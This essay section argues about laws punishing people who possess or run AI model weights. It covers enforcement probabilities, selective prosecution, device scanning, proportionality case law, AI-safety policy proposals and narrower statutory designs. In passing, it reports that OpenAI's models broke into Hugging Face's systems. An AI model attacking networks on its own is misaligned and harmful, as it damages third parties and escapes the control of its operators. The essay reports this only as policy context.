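New Zealand's gun ban gives some idea of what happens when a government bans something people already have. Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms after the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, and owners had until December to hand them in for compensation. The Auditor-General reported that owners had handed in or modified about 61,000 newly banned guns.

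Nobody knows what share of the total this was, because the country had no register of most of these guns. Estimates of the number in circulation ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so compliance could have been anywhere from about 25% to nearly 100%. The police did at least have a list of licensed gun owners to write to.

A model ban would start with no list of owners and would probably offer no compensation. Officials also could not confirm that someone had complied. Unlike a gun owner who hands in a rifle, a model owner could delete one copy in front of an official and keep another on a separate drive.

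### How likely is a prosecution?

Research suggests that the chance of getting caught deters crime more than the length of the sentence does. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached that conclusion in a widely cited 2013 review, and he found little evidence that making long sentences longer deters much additional crime. Most of the research concerns offences such as theft and violence, so it may not fully apply to downloading files. But a person who doesn't expect to be caught with a file has little reason to care whether the maximum sentence is five years or twenty.

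Suppose that one million people hold a banned model and prosecutors charge 100 of them each year. The risk to each person, if prosecutors choose at random, is

100 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 10,000 a year

Even after ten years, the chance of having been charged is only about 1 in 1,000. If everyone charged received the 20-year maximum, which no court would impose on all of them, the average expected punishment would be about 18 hours in prison for each year of holding the model. The record industry's campaign was more intense. Pew estimated that about 35 million American adults were downloading music in 2003, so 7,000 cases a year meant a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 5,000.

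Raising the risk to 1 in 100 would take 10,000 prosecutions a year. Federal courts sentence a little over 60,000 people a year for all crimes combined, so model owners would become one of the largest groups of federal defendants. Congress could instead double the maximum sentence at almost no cost, but Nagin's findings suggest this would deter few additional people.

These calculations assume that people know their actual risk. Publicity can make the risk seem larger for a while, as it apparently did in 2003. Companies may also obey a law that nobody enforces, because their lawyers, insurers and customers ask about it. The law would then mainly affect careful people, who are probably the least likely to do harm with a model.

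### Who would be prosecuted?

If prosecutors brought 100 cases among a million people, they would tend to charge people they already knew about, including suspects in other crimes and those who had publicly defied the ban. Something similar happened after the United States brought back draft registration in 1980. An estimated 674,000 young men had failed to register, but the government first prosecuted fewer than 20, all of whom had either told officials that they refused to register or been reported by others. One of them, David Wayte, argued that the government was punishing him for his protest. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1985 because he had not shown that the government chose him for that reason.

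A ban on Chinese models might also fall most heavily on people of Chinese descent. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to counter spying and the theft of trade secrets. MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90% of the defendants it identified were of Chinese heritage, and that many of the cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China rather than spying. The department ended the programme after concluding that it had created a perception of bias, though it denied that prosecutors had acted out of prejudice. A defendant who claims racial bias must usually show that prosecutors spared similar people of another race, which would be very difficult when nobody knows who the other million owners are.

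### Searching more computers

To catch more people, a government would have to search the devices of people who were not suspects. The Fourth Amendment generally forbids such searches inside the United States, but officers have much wider powers at the border. In the 2024 fiscal year, US Customs and Border Protection searched the devices of about 47,000 travellers out of some 420 million arrivals, or roughly one in 9,000. Checking everyone would be impractical, and travellers could leave their models at home.

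Software could check far more devices than officers could. In 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare photos on iPhones with fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers warned that governments could demand the same check for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Scanning for AI models would be the kind of expansion they warned about. It would also miss altered copies unless the software tested whether models on people's computers were derived from banned ones, which would require access to every large file those people owned.

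Even a very accurate scanner for banned models would produce many false reports. If it checked 100 million computers and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would report 10,000 computers that had none. The police would have to ignore most of those reports or search thousands of innocent people's homes.

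## Are users the right people to punish, and how severely?

Users are usually the wrong people to punish. Nearly everyone who holds a general-purpose model will do no harm with it, and developers and hosting companies can often prevent misuse more easily. Prison is easier to justify for people who keep a model made for committing a crime, or who intend to commit one with an ordinary model. Even then, the sentence should normally be shorter than the one for the crime itself.

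### The case for punishing users

A developer who publishes weights can't take them back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If researchers discovered a year after a model's release that it gives reliable instructions for making a dangerous virus, only the people who already had copies could delete them. A legislature that wanted the copies gone would have to require those people to delete them.

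A principle in Dries Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) partly supports this. Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, thinks people should answer for the decisions they control. Developers control training and release, companies that build products control what a model can access, and users control deliberate misuse. But he strongly supports open weights, and he would hold users responsible for misusing a model, not for having it.

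Users may also be the only people a court can reach. An American judge can't easily collect a fine from a company in Beijing that has no assets in the United States. Even a domestic developer may escape criminal liability. As Just Security explains, prosecutors usually have to prove knowledge or intent, and a general-purpose model has so many lawful uses that its developer rarely intends the crime, whereas a user who plans a fraud does intend it. *The Open Weight Paradox* adds that liability rules give companies a reason to be careful but don't address non-commercial misuse.

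Penalties might reduce demand too. The Supreme Court accepted that argument for abuse images in *Osborne*, and it works fairly well for specialised image generators, which some offenders sell. It works less well for free models because, as Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, open weights produce no revenue for a government to cut off. Moonshot could still lose some business if it had fewer American users, because people who try the free weights may later pay for its hosted service.

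### The case against

Suppose that one million people hold a model and ten of them would use it to cause serious harm. If the law punished everyone who held it, the share of those liable who would never have caused that harm would be

(1,000,000 − 10) ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.999%

These numbers are invented because nobody knows the real ones, and they don't settle the question. If each of the ten would kill 1,000 people, we would expect 10,000 deaths, or one for every 100 holders. Almost any government would act to prevent that.

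But a ban helps only if it stops some of the ten. Suppose 90% of the harmless holders obey the law and delete their copies, while all ten would-be attackers ignore it. About 100,000 holders remain, of whom 99.99% are harmless. The ban then prevents an attack only if the police happen to catch one of the ten.

Other people can often prevent harm at lower cost than users can. Stout argues that companies providing access to models may be the "least-cost avoiders", an economist's term for whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A company that runs a model for customers can see a suspicious pattern of requests and close the account. The police would need a warrant and a laboratory to find the same pattern on a laptop. The argument is persuasive for hosted models but much weaker for copies run at home, which no company monitors. A developer can still test a model before publishing it, and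 suppliers outside AI can refuse dangerous orders, as some makers of synthetic DNA already do.

Most of the harmful acts are already crimes. Hacking a hospital, defrauding a pensioner and making a biological weapon are illegal with or without AI. The law of attempt covers people who have started to carry out such a crime, and conspiracy covers people who have agreed to commit one together. These laws may miss someone working alone who has a model and a plan but hasn't yet acted on the plan. A narrow possession offence could fill that gap without covering everyone else who has the model.

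A broad ban could also make misuse harder to detect. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. The survey was about workplace rules, and people might take a prison sentence more seriously. But someone afraid to admit having a model is unlikely to report that it did something dangerous.

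### Whom would safety proposals punish?

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe have the most obvious reason to want penalties for possessing weights, but their best-known proposals focus mostly on those who train or publish models.

| Proposal | Whom it would mainly restrict or punish | Someone who holds or runs a model |
|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI's action plan, 2024 | Developers and publishers of powerful models | No specific offence of holding weights |
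| Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | Anyone handling a high-concern model without a permit | Needs a permit; using a frontier model without one is a misdemeanour |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | States, and through them large-scale trainers and some researchers | Can keep using existing models |
| PauseAI's proposal, 2024 | Developers | No offence of holding weights |

Gladstone AI, a small company that briefs officials on AI, wrote *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) under a contract with the US State Department, which did not endorse the plan. The plan recommends a liability system that could assign blame "across all levels of the AI supply chain", a phrase broad enough to include users. However, TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes the offence as publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly punishable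 by jail. Such a law would punish the person who posted the file but not those who downloaded it.

The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill from the Washington advocacy group Center for AI Policy, came much closer to punishing users. It corresponded to the part of Gladstone's plan on regulation and liability. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *RTFB*, the bill would have required separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment once a model counted as "high-concern", a category that included models at or very near the frontier of ability. A permit to possess one set of weights would not have covered another. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit could have meant six months to a year in jail. The bill exempted existing systems and reserved terms of 10 to 25 years for offenses such as training a model after officials had refused a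 permit.

Mowshowitz, who broadly supported the bill, thought an open model could almost never get a permit, because its developer could not monitor it or shut it down. If so, home users would have had no lawful way to run a new high-concern model. The Center's 2025 version kept the permits but based them on independent private audits.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a stricter limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model, and says the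 thresholds are meant to exempt most household use.

An ordinary hobbyist would be far below those limits. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. By that estimate, fine-tuning a model with 33 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, about 1/5,000 of the level for monitoring.

MIRI would also restrict some AI research, and each country would need an agency to enforce the rules at home, so researchers could face punishment under national law. Notes to one version of the treaty's *Article IX*, on verifying those research limits, suggest that countries explore expanding the concept of crimes against humanity. This very severe idea appears in an article about research rather than one about people who download models.

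PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes holding the creators of models liable for crimes that other people commit with them. It also suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, with methods like those used to ban "illegal pornographic media". Many countries enforce those bans partly by punishing possession, so the comparison could be used to support penalties for possession, which would go further than the proposal.

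One draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have countries prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession" of certain AI, presumably the systems it defines as dangerous, such as human-level AI. A country that joined would have to decide whether to enforce the prohibition by prosecuting individuals.

A different proposal would punish users for what their models do. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, suggests that anyone who runs DeepSeek at home should be civilly and criminally liable for its actions. Someone who ran it without incident would not be liable for anything. But if the model unexpectedly broke into a company's network, its owner could be convicted of a crime without having intended harm or even been careless. In that case, compensation would be fairer than prison.

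Many safety advocates oppose releasing dangerous weights partly because they don't want governments to police users. Mowshowitz argues in *On the Gladstone Report* that if dangerous models spread freely, officials would have to regulate every device that can run them. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about training. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. Their treaty would allow unmonitored clusters with the power of up to 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, each roughly 3 to 10 times as powerful as most home computers. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, a home computer could match what a 16-chip cluster can do now in about three and a half to four and a half years. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable".

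### Bills that target developers

Congress has recently considered several bills that would regulate developers instead of users. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to suspend users and shut their models down. Ignoring an emergency order could cost them up to $20 million a day.

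That threat would matter to OpenAI, but a shutdown order would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

Three other proposals, none of which is law, would give the government more control over AI models before release. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

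For open weights, approval before release is the most useful of these powers because it applies while somebody can still keep the files private. Liability after release may make a developer more careful, but it can't recall the files. State laws have mostly been milder. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in bills such as California's and New York's, on making developers publish safety frameworks.

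All these measures are weak against foreign developers. Moonshot, for example, could publish a model in Beijing without US permission. An American regulator could still give orders to American hosts and cloud companies, which would prevent much of the model's use without making it a crime to possess the weights.

### When may the state punish a risk?

Criminal law sometimes punishes people before any harm occurs. A drunk driver commits an offence even if they get home safely, because they have already put other people in danger. By contrast, when someone has an AI model on a disk, usually nothing happens unless that person, or somebody who gets the file from them, later decides to do harm.

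Andrew Ashworth, a criminal-law scholar at Oxford, considered this difference in a 2011 article, "The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences". He argued that the law should normally treat people as able to choose not to commit a crime, so punishing them because they might choose badly is unfair unless they already intend harm. He was more willing to accept possession offences for especially dangerous things such as guns, but he criticised English law for combining a five-year minimum sentence with strict liability. In 2007 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who said they had thought a stun gun was a torch.

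One reply to Ashworth is that waiting until someone shows intent to do harm can be too risky when one bad decision could kill thousands of people. Governments don't let people keep smallpox, even if most would be careful with it. This is a good reply for a model that would make a mass-casualty attack much easier, but it doesn't justify banning every model from a particular country, since nobody could use most of them for such an attack.

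Markus Dubber, a law professor in Toronto, was more concerned about the power possession offences give the police. In "Policing Possession", a 2001 article, he described them as a replacement for the old vagrancy laws, which let officers arrest people they considered suspicious. Possession is easy to prove, since the police need only find the thing and connect it to a person. Dubber calculated that about one in five prison or jail sentences in New York in 1998 was for a possession offence. His criticism applies well to a ban on common AI models. If millions of people had a banned model, police could use the ban against almost anyone whose laptop they searched for another reason.

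Ashworth's argument is weaker against an offence of running a model. An AI agent, a model that can act by itself, could cause damage without its owner deciding to do harm, as happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A person who knowingly connected a similar agent to the internet without safeguards would be more like the drunk driver than like someone who only stores a model. A legislature worried about AI escaping human control could therefore punish reckless operation without punishing storage.

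### Proportionality in Europe and Canada

Many European courts ask whether a restriction on people's freedom pursues a legitimate aim, helps achieve it, goes no further than necessary and has benefits that justify the harm it does. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to national laws when they carry out EU law, also prohibits penalties that are disproportionate to the offence.

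German courts can use this test even if weights aren't speech, because the German constitution protects a general freedom of action. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on possessing cannabis, but required prosecutors generally to drop cases about small amounts for occasional personal use. A court might similarly uphold a ban on AI models but protect a student who runs a small model at home.

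Canada's version of the test comes from another possession case, *R v Oakes* (1986). Police found David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and the law presumed that he meant to sell it unless he proved otherwise. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the presumption because having a small amount of a drug doesn't show an intention to sell it. Having a general-purpose model is even weaker evidence of what its owner plans to do. The decision would also make it difficult for Canada to copy the part of Britain's section 46A that requires the accused to prove ignorance.

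Under the *Oakes* test, a law that limits rights must have an important objective and be rationally connected to it. The law must also limit rights as little as reasonably possible, and its benefits must outweigh the harm to those rights. The court applied this test to private possession in *R v Sharpe* (2001). Robin Sharpe was charged with possessing child pornography and argued that the ban violated his freedom of expression.

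The judges upheld most of the ban. They accepted a "reasoned apprehension of harm" and did not require scientific proof that possession leads to abuse. But they created two exceptions where the risk to children was small and the intrusion on privacy was large. One covers written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps for themselves. The other covers private recordings of lawful sexual activity, made by or showing the person who keeps them.

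A Canadian ban on models built to generate abuse material would probably pass this test because Parliament could show a reasoned apprehension of harm and such models have hardly any legitimate use. But the first *Sharpe* exception might protect someone who trained a model only on their own drawings and kept the model and its output private. A ban on every Chinese model would probably fail because the government could protect its own networks, or restrict apps that send data to China, without prosecuting people who use a model offline.

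But proportionality doesn't always protect users. In 2003 the same court upheld Canada's ban on possessing cannabis. It rejected the argument that the constitution forbids imprisoning people for conduct that harms nobody else.

Canadian judges can also reject a sentence that is too severe. In *R v Smith* (1987), they struck down a seven-year minimum for importing drugs because it could apply to a young person driving home from a holiday with a single joint. Hawley's bill sets only a maximum, so a judge could give a student no prison time. The 20-year maximum is still hard to defend, because it is twice the usual maximum for a first federal offence of intentionally damaging someone's computer, and importing a model may damage nothing.

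### The weaker American limit

American courts give defendants much less protection from long sentences. The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", but the Supreme Court strikes down a prison sentence only when it is grossly disproportionate to the crime. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court upheld a sentence of life without parole for a man with no previous felony convictions who possessed 672 grams of cocaine. A person sentenced to several years for willfully importing a Chinese model would be unlikely to win an Eighth Amendment challenge.

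The same amendment's ban on excessive fines may be more useful. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash. Taking the money abroad was lawful, and his only crime was failing to report it. The Court held that the government could not confiscate the whole sum. A six-figure civil fine for downloading a free model looks similar, especially if the person used it only for coursework. The government would reply that importing a model threatens national security while failing to report cash does not, so the outcome would depend on how dangerous the model was.

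### What would people lose?

On July 24, 2026, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It argues that open weights increase competition, let customers keep control of their data, and let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own. According to Buytaert, more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed it.

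Many of the signatories have something to gain. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Hugging Face distributes the files. But independent bodies have identified some of the same benefits. Tech Policy Press' *NTIA's Balanced Approach* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission recognised potential gains for competition, privacy and auditing (letting outsiders check how a model behaves).

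The size of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open models contribute to the economy. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but this may not apply to language models, which differ from software such as web servers and operating systems.

Privacy is the clearest loss for an individual. A therapist can use a model on an office computer to help summarise notes without sending patients' secrets to another company. If the law banned only Chinese models, the therapist could switch to an American one, perhaps with worse results. If it banned all capable open models, the therapist would have to trust a hosted service or summarise the notes without a model's help.

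Security research would suffer too. The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The July attack supports this, since Hugging Face relied on Zhipu's model to investigate it. Under Hawley's bill, downloading that model from a foreign server for the investigation could have been a crime.

On the other side, the letter admits that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. Stout also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI considers open models "inherently decelerationist", because free competitors discourage investment in better ones. Stout replies that customers will still pay for the best models if those are worth the money. OpenAI sells such models, so it has an obvious interest in the argument. In any case, a concern about investment is a reason to consider trade policy rather than to prosecute a student.

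A more serious disagreement concerns models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* reports the argument that restricting models trained on biological data could make biological weapons harder to design. Mowshowitz would not allow open release of models with sufficiently dangerous abilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position. According to Buytaert, he calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good but wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. This approach would preserve most of the benefits the letter describes, since few people need a model that can help design a virus.

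### Four narrower designs

A legislature that still wanted to punish users could write a much narrower law than Hawley's bill. Consider three people. A student uses a small Qwen model for coursework. A security researcher has a model that criminals fine-tuned to write attack code and uses it, with clients' permission, to test their networks. A would-be attacker has the same ordinary model as the student but plans to break into a hospital's computers.

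| Design | Student | Security researcher | Would-be attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime only with proof of harmful intent | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if prosecutors can prove the plan |
| Crime to have a purpose-built model | Not guilty | Guilty unless the law exempts authorised testing | Not guilty, because the model is an ordinary one |
| Crime to have a model on a published list | Guilty only if the model is listed | Guilty if it is listed and the researcher has no licence | Guilty only if the model is listed |
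| Civil penalty for keeping a listed model after a surrender period | Fined only if the model is listed and the student keeps it | Needs a permit to keep a listed model | Fined if the model is listed and officials find it |

Requiring proof of intent separates these three people best. The offence would resemble Britain's offence of obtaining a tool for computer crime, but it should also cover someone who forms the plan after downloading the model. Prosecutors would need evidence such as messages or a map of the hospital's network, so a careful attacker who works alone and writes nothing down might escape conviction. Suspicious questions should not be enough to prove intent, because a novelist and a criminal might both ask a model how ransomware works.

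A ban on purpose-built models is easier to enforce because prosecutors don't have to prove what the owner planned. It suits abuse generators, which have almost no lawful use, better than attack tools, which defenders need. The ban may also catch fewer criminals over time, because they will have less need for purpose-built models as general-purpose ones improve.

People would know which models they can't keep if officials published a list that included derivatives and a simple way to check a file. Before the government blocks a release, Buytaert would ask whether the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than other available tools already do, and whether a ban would meaningfully reduce that danger. Officials could adapt those two questions to decide which models to list. Kimi K3 would qualify only if they had strong evidence on both points. But the list would also show attackers which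 models are worth finding.

A list doesn't have to make possession a crime. Britain can temporarily ban a new drug while experts study it. During the ban, supplying the drug is an offence but having it for personal use is not, although police can confiscate it. A similar rule for newly listed models would stop American hosts from distributing them while officials decided whether they were dangerous enough to justify a permanent ban.

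Civil penalties with a surrender period would be the mildest design for ordinary owners. The government might give people 90 days to delete a listed model and then fine those who knowingly kept it, perhaps $500 for an individual's first violation and much more for a company. Researchers could apply for a permit during the same period. Officials couldn't verify every deletion. A fine that small also wouldn't deter someone planning an attack on a hospital, who would need to be charged under the intent offence. To avoid a repeat of the DirecTV letters, the law should require officials to prove that the person had the model and to send a warning before imposing a fine, with no fine for anyone who deleted the model after the warning.
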